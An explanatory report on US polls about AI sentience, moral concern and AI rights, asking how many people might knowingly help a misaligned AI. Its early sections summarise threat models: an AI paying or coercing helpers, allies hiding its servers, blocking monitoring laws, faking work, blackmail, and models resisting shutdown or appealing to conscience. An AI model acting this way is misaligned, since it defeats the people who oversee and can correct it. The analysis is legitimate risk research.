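# Public belief in AI sentience and support for AI rights: what the surveys show, and how many people a misaligned AI could draw on

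## Why it matters how many people see AI as a being with rights

Since 2021, researchers have asked the public whether any artificial intelligence (AI) can feel, whether the law should protect AI systems for their own sake, and how people would react if AI replaced humanity. Much of the data comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 about one in five US adults thought some AI was already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Most other polls are also American.

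The question reached a wide public in 2022. That February Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". In June Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection. Google dismissed him, and the story received worldwide coverage. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, letting anyone with a browser talk to such a system. The first AIMS round ran about seven months before the Lemoine affair, and the second ran in April and May 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

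The debate has grown louder since. Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist, suggested in May 2026 that Anthropic's chatbot Claude may be conscious, according to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026). Anthropic treats the question as open. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says there is no evidence that AI is conscious, and in November he expressed concern that "a surprising number of people on X" take AI rights seriously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). Polls are a better guide than X to how many people hold that view. A further question is what the polls imply about how many people would knowingly side with an AI system that worked against human interests.

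### What an AI could gain from human helpers

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) examines ways such a system might gain power, partly to show how hard each would be. It could get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion. It could also gain social influence by lobbying, blocking laws that would allow monitoring, or backing particular candidates and parties. Carlsmith pays a lot of attention to secrecy, but he acknowledges in a footnote that such systems might at some point operate openly, with some human support or tolerance.

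Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, describes in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* how human allies could help an AI avoid being shut down. Software runs on servers whose owner can switch them off, but allies could rent servers and buildings in their own names, and these would look to the authorities like ordinary human property. In return, the allies might get valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and some might act on a sincere promise of better treatment once AIs are in charge. Karnofsky assumes only that the AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, not that it has superhuman intellect. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. A fairly modest amount of safe property would house a great many of them.

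Legal rights would protect a misaligned AI better than individual sympathizers could. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told the Guardian that giving advanced models rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", and he claims that some models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments (Landymore, *Drive to Survive*). *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) calls personhood for today's leading AI systems unjustified and disastrous, and counts loss of control among the legal dangers. According to Carlsmith's report, an AI that wants people to deploy it has a reason to appeal to their consciences about how they treat it, whether or not the appeal has merit (he expects that in some cases it will). Such an appeal is therefore weak evidence that the AI suffers.

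The number of human allies a misaligned AI would need depends on the task. Renting a warehouse takes a handful of people, while passing a law against switching AIs off takes a large bloc of voters or legislators who fear one. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) suggest in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* that even a tiny faction convinced of AI consciousness could join "AI insurgents" and, with capable AI tools, pose a serious security threat.

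Two points make all this less certain. First, human help may not matter for long. Carlsmith notes that an AI could more easily control automated factories and weapons than ones that need workers, and Karnofsky describes AIs that stay on a company's servers and fake their work without any accomplice. Second, many people want AI rights in order to keep humans safe. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) is the main example. *Beyond Control* lays out their reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Humans who see an AI using resources for ends they reject do best to shut it down. The AI foresees this and does best to resist, so each side has a reason to strike first.

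Rights might change those incentives by giving an AI something to lose. Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* similarly argues against Bengio's position on the grounds that an AI with no right to self-preservation may be less willing to cooperate. The main question is whether a misaligned AI would keep a bargain once it was strong enough to break it. Whoever is right, a respondent who supports AI rights may be hoping to prevent the conflict in which an AI would need allies.

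### Deceived helpers and knowing ones

Polls on AI rights can't be used to count the people who would help an AI for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it. For example, a man might rent storage space to a firm he has only dealt with by email, without knowing that it is a front for an AI. He would be helping the AI without taking a side. Carlsmith mentions shell companies and the impersonation of humans as ways for an AI to hide, and neither requires anyone to think well of AI. Blackmail doesn't require it either.

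Here, an AI system's constituency means the people who would act on its behalf knowing that it is an AI. They may still be wrong about what goes on inside it. Imagining the Digital Future's *Dangers arise as AI becomes humanlike* describes the "Garland test", named after the director of *Ex Machina*, which a machine passes if a person feels it is conscious while knowing that it is a machine. Someone who feels this way about a chatbot and hides a server to save it from deletion belongs to its constituency even if the chatbot feels nothing.

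Someone who knows she is helping an AI but believes its aims are kind is a difficult case. She counts as a knowing helper, though she might stop helping if she learned its real aims. Paid helpers are also a difficult case, because they work for the money, whatever they think about the AI's feelings.

Some people already express sympathy for AI in print. An opinion piece in Salon (2025) urged readers to recognise AI as sentient, grant it rights that include writing its own code and reproducing, and perhaps ally with it against "techno-oligarchs". In *The Hypocrisy of "AI Alignment" Talk* (2025), Peter Mawhorter, an academic at Wellesley College, rejects the claim that human-level AI is near. He still promises to welcome AI "comrades" if they arrive and to help AI servants become comrades, but he would not welcome AI overlords. The two writers would probably give similar answers to a survey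 about AI rights, but an AI seeking domination could count on support from at most one of them.

### Beliefs that people can hold separately

Newspaper accounts tend to run together several views that a person can hold one at a time.

The widest is that an AI has subjective experience: a point of view from which it perceives or feels things. Sentience is narrower. AIMS defines it for respondents as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". Anyone who thinks an AI suffers must also think it has experiences, but the reverse does not follow. Fernandez and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, in which people without philosophical training were readier to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. (Philosophers dispute how to read the result.)

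Believing that an AI is sentient does not necessarily lead to moral concern, the view that how people treat an AI matters for the AI's own sake. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* compares AI with pigs. People generally agree that pigs feel pain but still disagree strongly about how to treat them. In one of the futures that Fernandez and colleagues sketch, most people are convinced that AI is conscious, but few of them care how it is treated.

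People can also be concerned for an AI without believing it is conscious. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, whose argument Fernandez and colleagues summarise, hold that an AI merits moral consideration if there is even a one in a thousand chance that it is conscious. Someone who accepts this could be 99.9% sure that an AI is not conscious and still take its possible interests into account. They would not have to support AI rights, because human interests may outweigh the AI's every time.

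AI rights are legal protections or entitlements that an AI system itself holds, ranging from a ban on cruelty to full legal personhood. An AI would not have to be sentient to hold them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* sets aside whether AIs can suffer and argues that humans would benefit from a legal order that gives AIs less reason to rebel or steal.

The last is the replacement of humanity by AI as the dominant or only intelligent life. Fernandez and colleagues report that some members of the "effective accelerationism" movement, which wants technology to advance as fast as possible, already regard superintelligent AI as the rightful successor to humankind. Someone who values intelligence above everything else could agree while believing that the successor feels nothing and needs no rights.

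Many Americans think sentient AIs deserve respect but would also ban their development. In the main 2023 round of the AIMS survey, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 61.5% supported a ban on developing sentience in AI. If both percentages are of the full sample, at least about a third of respondents held both views.

### How a poll of this kind works

AIMS, like most online surveys, uses opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, often for pay. The textbook method is to draw names from the population at random. Anthis and colleagues recruited through several commercial panels, including Ipsos iSay, Dynata and Disqo, and matched each sample to census figures for age, gender, race, income and education. "Nationally representative" here means matched on those traits. They removed respondents who failed an attention check halfway through,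 and people who had taken one round could not take the next.

Small mismatches remain, and weighting corrects them. In the 2021 sample, 54% of respondents were women, against 52% of the adult population, so a statistician counts each woman's answer as 52/54 of a response, or 0.96, and each man's as 48/46, or 1.04. People with postgraduate degrees made up 16% of the sample and 13% of the population, so their answers also count for less. The second correction slightly upsets the first, so a computer repeats the adjustments until all the traits match the population, a procedure called raking. It can only correct for traits the pollster has measured. If people who join survey panels are keener on technology than others of the same age, sex and schooling, raking won't remove that difference.

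The margin of error is the range within which chance alone would move a result in about 95 samples out of 100. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, it is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If half of 1,100 respondents give an answer, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way, the figure Anthis and colleagues quote. The formula assumes a random sample. For an opt-in panel, it gives only a rough estimate of chance error and doesn't account for who signs up, how carefully they read, or how the wording influences their answers.

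Wording matters because most of these questions are agree-disagree items. Respondents see a statement, such as one supporting legal rights for sentient AIs, and choose from six answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a separate "no opinion" option at the end and no neutral midpoint. The headline percentage usually combines the "somewhat agree" answers with the stronger ones, so it is a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Respondents also see a definition, and the AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" includes virtual copies of human brains and machines that do not exist yet, so one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of an uploaded person.

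These limits matter most when the group being measured is small. One per cent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, but in a sample of 1,100 it is eleven respondents, and the result would be the same if all eleven had clicked the wrong box.

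## Belief that today's AI is sentient

The Sentience Institute has asked Americans in successive rounds of its AIMS survey whether any existing AI is sentient. In the third wave, at the end of 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% weren't sure. Other researchers have asked Americans similar questions and found figures as low as 7% and as high as two-thirds, and one small study found more than 90%. Most of that spread comes from how the questions were worded and how the researchers counted the answers, and very little comes from people changing their minds between surveys.

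### The AIMS question

The institute surveyed 1,232 adults in 2021 and 1,169 in 2023. It also ran a supplementary survey of 1,099 people in 2023, and surveyed another 1,099 in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported the 2024 results more than a year later. The team preregistered the third wave, publicly committing to their plans before collecting the data. In 2021 they also recorded the answers they expected, and respondents credited AI with more of a mind than the team had predicted.

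The question about existing AI can be answered yes, no or not sure, and respondents see it after reading the survey's definitions of sentience and of "robots/AIs". A few other questions take this form. The rest of the questionnaire includes agree-disagree statements, ratings on a numerical scale and open guesses, such as how many years until AI is sentient.

The word "any" makes it easier to say yes, because someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a clever autocomplete may still suspect that a laboratory somewhere has built a sentient AI. The definition of sentience makes it harder, because someone who thinks an AI perceives things without feeling good or bad about them should answer no. It isn't known how many respondents have the definition in mind when they answer.

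In 2023, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% weren't sure. The yes share was 1.8 points lower in late 2024, which is within the margin of error. The standard error of the difference between two samples is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). For 2023, *p* is 0.188 and *n* is 1,169. For 2024, *p* is 0.17. Pauketat and colleagues calculate that their 1,099 weighted interviews are as precise as 1,023 equally weighted ones, so *n* is 1,023. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the 95% margin on the difference is about 3.2 points either way.

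A drop of 1.8 points is well inside that margin. If opinion had not changed, two samples of this size would still differ by at least this much about one time in four. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of just over 1. The 2024 percentages are unweighted, which adds a little more uncertainty. Chatbots came into common use during these eighteen months, but on these figures the share of Americans who think AI is sentient did not rise by more than a point or two. The AIMS series ends in 2024, so its latest figure is nearly two years old.

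Pauketat and colleagues exclude "no opinion" answers when they calculate percentages for the agree-disagree items, but they keep "not sure" answers in the sentience question. Excluding those too would raise the 17% to 27%, or 17/(17 + 45), and the 2023 figure to 31%. These higher figures are the better comparison for polls that forced people to choose.

Pauketat and colleagues also asked whether sentient AI is possible. In the late 2024 sample, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% weren't sure. If everyone who thinks sentient AI exists also thinks it is possible, then nearly half of those who think it possible believe it already exists. Only about 18% of the whole sample hold the view that cautious experts most often express, that sentient AI could exist but doesn't yet.

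Many of these people had little contact with AI. Pauketat and colleagues gave respondents a list of experiences, such as having a conversation with a robot or AI, talking about AI with a friend, or reading a book about AI ethics. Two years after ChatGPT's release, 48% reported none of them, and 29% reported having a conversation with a robot or AI. Some may have used a chatbot or voice assistant without thinking of it as a conversation, but much of the sample was probably judging AI from films and headlines.

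AIMS also has a less direct measure, called mind perception, which averages ratings from 0 to 100 of how far existing AI can think analytically, be rational, experience emotions and have feelings. In late 2024 the average was 45.6 before weighting. Anthis and colleagues found that respondents rated AI much higher on analytic thought than on feelings, a gap the average hides. For example, a respondent who gives 80 for each of the two reasoning items and 10 for each of the two feeling items scores 45, and could consistently answer no to the question about sentience.

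### Asking for a probability

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked people how probable they thought AI sentience was. Unlike a yes-or-no question, this separates someone who thinks it vanishingly unlikely from someone who would put it at 30%. The survey, run in May 2024, covered 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers. The adults came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and the sample was balanced by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation but not by education or income. The researchers had published in the main machine-learning conferences or one journal in 2022. Of the 9,407 invited, 6.2% are in the final sample. The invitation offered 50 dollars and said only that the survey was about AI, which should have kept people with strong views on machine consciousness from being especially likely to respond. With such a low response rate,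 though, the sample could still differ considerably from the profession.

Dreksler and colleagues asked about subjective experience rather than sentience, which is narrower. Their examples for respondents included seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain, so an AI that had visual experiences but no feelings about them would count.

They split respondents between two versions of the forecasting question. In one, people gave the probability that AI with subjective experience would exist by certain dates, including the date of the survey. In the other, they gave the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The figures for "now" come only from people who saw the first version. Their answers were:

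| AI with subjective experience exists | Public, median | Public, mean | Researchers, median | Researchers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 5% | 16% | 1% | 12% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 36% | 25% | 34% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 58% | 70% | 61% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. A few answers far from the rest can pull the mean away from the median. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5%, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5%. The mean is 16.2%, and the last two people account for 12 of those 16.2 points. These answers are invented, but their median and mean match the public's almost exactly, and their spread is similar (the standard deviation in the survey was 24 points).

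The typical respondent thought it very unlikely that AI had subjective experience in 2024, and a minority thought it at least fairly likely. The published averages don't give the exact size of that minority, but they do show that fewer than a third of respondents put the probability at 50% or more. If a third had, the mean would have been at least 16.7% even if everyone else had said zero, and the actual mean was 16.3%. The true share is probably much smaller, because other respondents' answers of 5% or 10% also raise the mean.

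The researchers' answers are skewed in the same way. Half of them gave 1% or less, but their mean was 12%, so some people who publish in the field's leading venues must have given high figures. In the estimates for 2100, the medians are higher than the means, because the outliers are now people who think that AI will never have experiences. Dreksler and colleagues also asked how likely it is that AI will never have them. The median answer was 25% among the public and 10% among researchers.

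The other version of the question, which asked respondents to name a year, produced a median of 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance, among both the public and the researchers. For a 90% chance, the public's median was 2075 and the researchers' was 2100. Members of the public who saw fixed dates gave only a 60% chance by 2100. The two versions differ partly because respondents who had to name a year could not answer "never", so even firm sceptics had to give a date. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable. The two versions agree much better around the 50% mark, and a statistical test showed no significant difference.

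AIMS respondents expect sentience far sooner: according to Pauketat and colleagues, the general public expects it within two to five years. Pauketat and colleagues asked people to guess the number of years until robots/AIs become sentient, which assumes they will. A single guess also doesn't show how confident the person is, whereas someone who names 2050 as the year by which sentience is 50% likely also gives a 50% chance that it happens later or never.

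Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether an AI would need subjective experience to do various jobs as well as a human. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No job got that answer from a majority of the researchers. This difference may matter more as AI improves. Someone who believes that good therapy requires real feeling, and then gets good therapy from a chatbot, may either drop that belief or decide that the chatbot has feelings.

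### Rating ChatGPT from 1 to 100

For their 2024 paper *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models*, Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Steve Fleming of University College London surveyed 300 people in the US, chosen to mirror the population on several traits. They asked how far ChatGPT was capable of conscious experience, and also asked about other mental states, such as reasoning, planning and feeling emotions, and how often people used the tool.

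About two-thirds of respondents attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more were more likely to do so. In a University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto says that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

Two-thirds of the 300 people surveyed did not give ChatGPT the lowest rating for consciousness, with a margin of error of about 5 points, but this doesn't show that two-thirds think it is conscious. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a follow-up study, describes the kind of scale involved. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"), so any answer above 1 counts as allowing for some consciousness. A person who answers 8 may mean that ChatGPT is almost certainly not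 conscious, that it is conscious to a very faint degree, or that they don't like giving extreme answers.

Later papers have repeated the finding in general terms. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review, reports that most US participants attributed at least some form of phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience) to language models, and classes this as over-attribution. The summary is accurate, but it could mislead readers who don't know that the typical American in Dreksler's survey put the odds of AI sentience today at 5%.

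The highest figure comes from *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), an online survey of 123 people, 87% of whom had used a chatbot at least once. At the end, respondents rated the likelihood that AI could experience subjective consciousness on a five-point scale. Eleven chose the lowest point, "completely unlikely". The paper counts the other 112 (91%) as accepting that AI could be conscious in some way, including everyone who chose 2 out of 5. The question also asked what AI *could* experience, so someone could give a high rating with future AI in mind without believing that today's AI is conscious.

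### Two YouGov polls on consciousness

The most recent figure is from a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 US adult citizens, conducted between 31 March and 2 April 2026. When asked how likely it was that some AI systems would eventually develop consciousness, 7% chose the answer "They already have". Another 9% said it definitely would happen, 24% that it probably would, 19% that it probably wouldn't and 14% that it definitely wouldn't, while 27% weren't sure.

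YouGov drew the sample from its own opt-in panel and weighted it by gender, age, race, education, region, voting record and party. The weights ran from about 0.05 to 5, so one person's answer could count almost a hundred times as much as another's. Such uneven weights reduce precision. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for answers near 50%, which implies that the 1,099 interviews are about as precise as 660 equally weighted ones. For an answer of 7%, the margin is about 2 points, so chance alone would put the true figure between 5% and 9%. The 7% is well below the 17% in AIMS, even allowing for error in both.

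YouGov had asked the same question a year earlier, on 30 April 2025. *How likely do you think it is that some artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists the answers of 3,516 adults as 10, 17, 28, 12, 8 and 25%. If these are in the same order as the 2026 options, as their pattern suggests, 10% said AI was already conscious, 45% said it definitely or probably would be, 20% said it definitely or probably wouldn't be, and 25% weren't sure.

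On that reading, Americans became more sceptical over the year. The share who said that AI consciousness definitely or probably won't happen rose from 20% to 33%, far more than sampling error can explain. The share who answered "already" fell from 10% to 7%, which is less clearly a real change. The drop is just outside the margin of error if the 2025 sample had similar weights, but both figures are rounded, and an unrounded gap of 2 points would fall inside it. The 2025 poll also covered adults and the 2026 poll adult citizens, a small difference that could explain some of the change but hardly 13 points.

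Neither AIMS nor YouGov shows an increase in the share of Americans who believe in conscious AI, although the subject has had far more publicity. That is a little surprising given the link that Colombatto and Fleming found between using ChatGPT and attributing consciousness to it. If use caused the belief, the spread of chatbots should have made it more common. Perhaps the people most inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT were also the first to use it. Or use may increase belief, but other influences, including familiarity with a chatbot's mistakes, cancel out the increase.

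### Other countries

All of the surveys of the general public so far with more than a few hundred people are American. The researchers in Dreksler's study come from conferences with authors from all over the world, including China and Israel, but they are not typical of the general public.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys of people in dozens of countries. In 2025 about a third of participants said that they had at some point felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. This figure is valuable because there are few others, but it measures something different from AIMS. The question joins two experiences, so a person who once felt understood by a chatbot could say yes without ever thinking that it was conscious. It also covers any past impression, including one that lasted only a few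 minutes. The figure is therefore better evidence of how often chatbots give the impression of a mind than of how many people believe that they have one.

### Why the answers run from 7% to over 90%

| Question | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS: is any existing robot or AI sentient? | April–May 2023 | 1,169 US adults | 18.8% yes, 42.2% no, 39.0% not sure |
| AIMS: same question | November–December 2024 | 1,099 US adults | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
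| Dreksler and colleagues: probability that AI has subjective experience now | May 2024 | 825 US adults, split between two versions | median 5%, mean 16% |
| Dreksler and colleagues: same question | May 2024 | 582 AI researchers, split between two versions | median 1%, mean 12% |
| Colombatto and Fleming: how far is ChatGPT capable of conscious experience? | published 2024 | 300 US residents | about two-thirds attribute some degree |
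| *Identifying Features*: how likely is it that AI could be conscious? (1 to 5) | published 2025 | 123 online respondents | 91% above the lowest point |
| YouGov: will some AI eventually develop consciousness? | 30 April 2025 | 3,516 US adults | 10% "already", if the answer order matches 2026 |
| Global Dialogues: has an AI ever seemed conscious or understood your emotions? | 2025 | people in dozens of countries | about a third |
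| YouGov: will some AI eventually develop consciousness? | March–April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | 7% "already", 27% not sure |

The results vary mostly because some figures count only people who say "yes", while others include everyone who doesn't rule it out. Dreksler's median of 5% means that at least half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, so the survey could be accurately reported as either "Most Americans think that AI might already be conscious" or "Most Americans think it very unlikely that AI is conscious". The researchers' answers could also be reported either way, since at least half gave a probability of 1% or more. In AIMS, the "yes" and "not sure" answers add up to 55% who did not rule out that a sentient AI exists, which is not far from Colombatto and Fleming's two-thirds.

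Compared this way, the surveys mostly agree. Most Americans do not rule out that some AI already has experiences of some kind, and between about 7% and 20% say outright that it does. The second figure is the relevant one for a belief people might act on, because someone who gives AI sentience a 3% chance has not ruled it out but does not believe in it either.

Much of the spread from 7% to 19% seems to come from the answer options. YouGov's question is about the future, and the present is only one of its six options. People who vaguely sense that AI is heading towards consciousness can choose "definitely" or "probably will happen", and most of the sympathetic answers were one of these two. AIMS has a separate question about existing AI with no such middle answer, so the same people must choose between yes, no and not sure. The gap between the polls of late 2024 and spring 2025, 17% against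 10%, is hard to attribute to events because they were only five months apart. The panels also differ. When Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to a second sample, from Prolific, only 11% said that sentient AI exists, which casts some doubt on all of these numbers.

The effect of the noun is harder to measure. AIMS mentions happiness and suffering when it defines "sentience", while Dreksler's survey counts merely seeing and hearing as "subjective experience". The YouGov question doesn't define "consciousness", so some respondents may have taken it to mean intelligence or self-awareness. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that people become more sceptical when a definition stresses pleasure and pain. If so, the AIMS wording should give the lowest figure in the table. It doesn't, which is another reason to think that the answer format matters more than the noun.

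People attribute thinking to machines much more readily than any of these three. The follow-up study on trust in ChatGPT separates twenty mental states into "intelligence" (reasoning, planning, memory) and "experience" (fear, pleasure, guilt), because earlier work had found that people judge the two separately. Poll answers on whether AI can think would therefore be a poor measure of how many people believe it can suffer.

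Naming a product could make people either more or less likely to say that AI is sentient. When asked about "any robot or AI", respondents can count an AI in a secret laboratory or a film robot they half believe in. When asked about "ChatGPT", they have to judge something they can try for themselves. They may be more likely to call it sentient if it has comforted them, or less likely if they have seen it get a sum wrong. We can't tell from Colombatto and Fleming's figure which way the wording shifts answers, because they changed the scale as well as the subject.

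People who aren't sure outnumber the believers by at least two to one in both AIMS and the 2026 YouGov poll. Some have never thought about it and would answer differently next week. Others may have thought about it and concluded that nobody can tell. YouGov asked whether humans would be able to know if an AI ever became conscious, and 31% said yes, 23% said it would be impossible and 46% weren't sure. Dreksler's respondents were no more decided. The public and the researchers both gave a median likelihood of 60% that people would be able to tell. For someone who thinks the evidence could never settle the matter, "not sure" is a considered answer, and a long argument from a persuasive chatbot need not change it.

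## Moral concern and support for AI rights

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71.1% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respectful treatment, although only 18.8% thought that a sentient AI existed. Support was lower for more demanding statements. Several statements have two figures, one for robots and AIs in general and one for sentient ones, both calculated as shares of the people who gave an opinion.

| Statement (paraphrased) | AIs in general | Sentient AIs | Difference |
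|---|---|---|---|
| They deserve respectful treatment | 55.7% | 71.1% | 15.4 points |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% | 15.5 points |
| I would consider joining a demonstration for them | 29.3% | 35.6% | 6.3 points |
| They should have legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 points |

More than half of respondents supported respect even for AIs in general, probably because a person can be polite to a chatbot, or disapprove of someone who kicks a delivery robot, without giving anything up or believing that the machine minds. The other statements are more demanding. If reprogramming an AI required its consent, a company would lose a power over its own product, and legal rights would bind courts and firms.

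For AIs in general, 27 to 30% of respondents support each of the last three statements. The margin of error at 30% in a sample of 1,100 is just under 3 points either way, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance.

### What the word "sentient" changes

Survey statements about sentient AIs concern how people should treat an AI if it could feel happiness and suffering, so someone who is certain that no AI feels anything can still agree with them. The 37.7% who support legal rights for sentient AIs therefore don't all want rights for existing AIs such as ChatGPT. Even if everyone who believed in 2023 that sentient AI existed also wanted it to have rights, they would make up only about half of that 37.7%.

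The condition also means people don't have to judge whether an AI can feel, a question 39% of respondents couldn't answer. They do have to weigh that doubt when a statement is about AIs in general. The word "sentient" raises agreement by about 15 points for the two statements on how people should treat AIs, but by only 6 for the one about joining a demonstration. Whether someone goes on marches probably depends more on the person than on what the AI feels. If separate samples answered the two versions, chance could produce a gap of about 4 points, so even the smallest difference in the table is probably real.

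More surprisingly, 26.8% supported legal rights for AIs in general, 8 points more than the share who thought sentient AI existed. Some of these people may have been thinking of future machines, which the AIMS definition of "robots/AIs" includes. Others may support rights for reasons unrelated to feelings, just as companies can own property and go to court although nobody thinks they suffer.

AIMS respondents also rated their moral concern for particular kinds of AI, including companion robots, cleaning robots, personal assistants and language models. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, found that the kind of AI accounted for only about 5% of the variation in these ratings. Respondents also judged whether sentient AIs, animals and the environment belong in the "moral circle", the set of things whose treatment matters morally.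 The difference between these groups accounted for about 25% of the variation, and AIs ranked last.

Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident respondents would need to be that an AI had experiences before granting it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among the public and 65% among AI researchers. Sebo and Long think that one chance in a thousand is enough. The public's median forecast for the existence of any AI with experiences was 5% for 2024 and 60% for 2100, still below the 67% threshold. The comparison is rough, because a person might think that some AI has experiences without being confident about any particular one, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

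Based on these figures, the typical American would not yet give today's AI any moral weight for its own sake. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so a minority would need far less evidence than the median respondent.

### Why support for legal rights can be 11, 27 or 38%

In June 2026, the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights asked voters about AI rights in a survey of 2,585 people that covered a wide range of political issues. The Center Square, the news service that ran the survey, reported in its *Poll* (2026) that 77% of registered voters thought AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, 11% thought advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% weren't sure.

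The drop from 38% to 27% within AIMS comes from removing the condition that the AI is sentient. The further drop from 27% to 11% probably comes mostly from offering respondents an alternative. An agree-disagree statement presents one proposal by itself, so even mild agreement counts as support. In the June poll, supporters had to choose rights over an answer that promised human control.

Many people want both protection for AIs and human control over them. A woman might think that nobody should be allowed to torment a machine that can suffer, and also that humans must stay in charge of all machines. She would agree that sentient AIs should have legal rights, because a law against cruelty would give them one. She might "somewhat agree" that AIs in general should have rights, to be on the safe side. In June 2026 she would almost certainly have chosen "tool", because it was the only answer that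 mentioned human control and because "personhood" goes much further than she wants. Pollsters could record her as a supporter on two of the three questions, even though her views stayed the same.

Answers look different when a question offers a middle option. In September 2025 the survey company Verasight asked 353 Americans who had used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support which statement was closest to their view. *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports that 38% said some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations, and 8% said advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans. Another 34% said no AI should have legal rights however capable it is, and 20% weren't sure. People who use AI for emotional support are not typical of the country, so the 46% who accepted some kind of rights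 is probably too high for Americans in general. More than four in five of that 46% chose limited rights, and without that option they would have had to choose between no rights and rights similar to those of humans.

How undecided people are counted matters much less here. Leaving out the 12% who weren't sure in June 2026 raises support for rights only from 11% to 12.5%. A real change in opinion is harder to rule out, since the AIMS figures are three years older and YouGov found Americans becoming more sceptical about AI consciousness between 2025 and 2026. But the change would have to be very large to explain most of the gap.

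The 11% figure is the best available estimate of the share of voters who would put AI rights ahead of keeping AI under human control. The 38% figure is closer to the share who would want the law to protect an AI if they were convinced it could suffer.

### Which rights people would grant

Dreksler and colleagues asked people to suppose they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, and then to rate what it should be owed and what it should owe others. Duties had the most support, with strong majorities of both the public and the AI researchers surveyed agreeing that such an AI should be accountable for its actions, treat others well, and behave honestly and fairly. Protections came next, including respect, legal protection and being cared for as people care for pets. Autonomy and civil and political rights, such as free expression, citizenship and voting, were among the least supported.

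Computing rights, which include updates and maintenance, access to energy, and self-development, were also in the bottom group. Even so, 49% of the public agreed with them, compared with 35% of researchers.

Duties for AI may be popular partly because they require nothing of humans. They also fit a wish to keep AI under control, since people can blame and correct a being that has duties. Respondents were divided over whether the welfare of an AI with subjective experience should be protected for its own sake. Their support for protecting AIs was much lower than their support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to their support for protecting businesses.

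An earlier study found a similar ranking. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked online users about eleven rights that the law might one day give to autonomous machines. The users opposed most of them but favoured protection from cruel treatment. This protection limits what people may do to a machine but doesn't give the machine anything to use against its owner.

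Martínez and Winter (2021) provide the most detailed comparison between AI and other groups in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,061 US adults. They asked how much the legal system protects nine groups and how much it should, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked which groups include at least some "persons" whose interests the law should protect, and which should have standing (the ability to bring a lawsuit) in at least some cases. The questions about AI assumed that it could feel pleasure and pain.

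| Group | Protection now (0–100) | Protection wanted (0–100) | Includes "persons" | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
| People outside it | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
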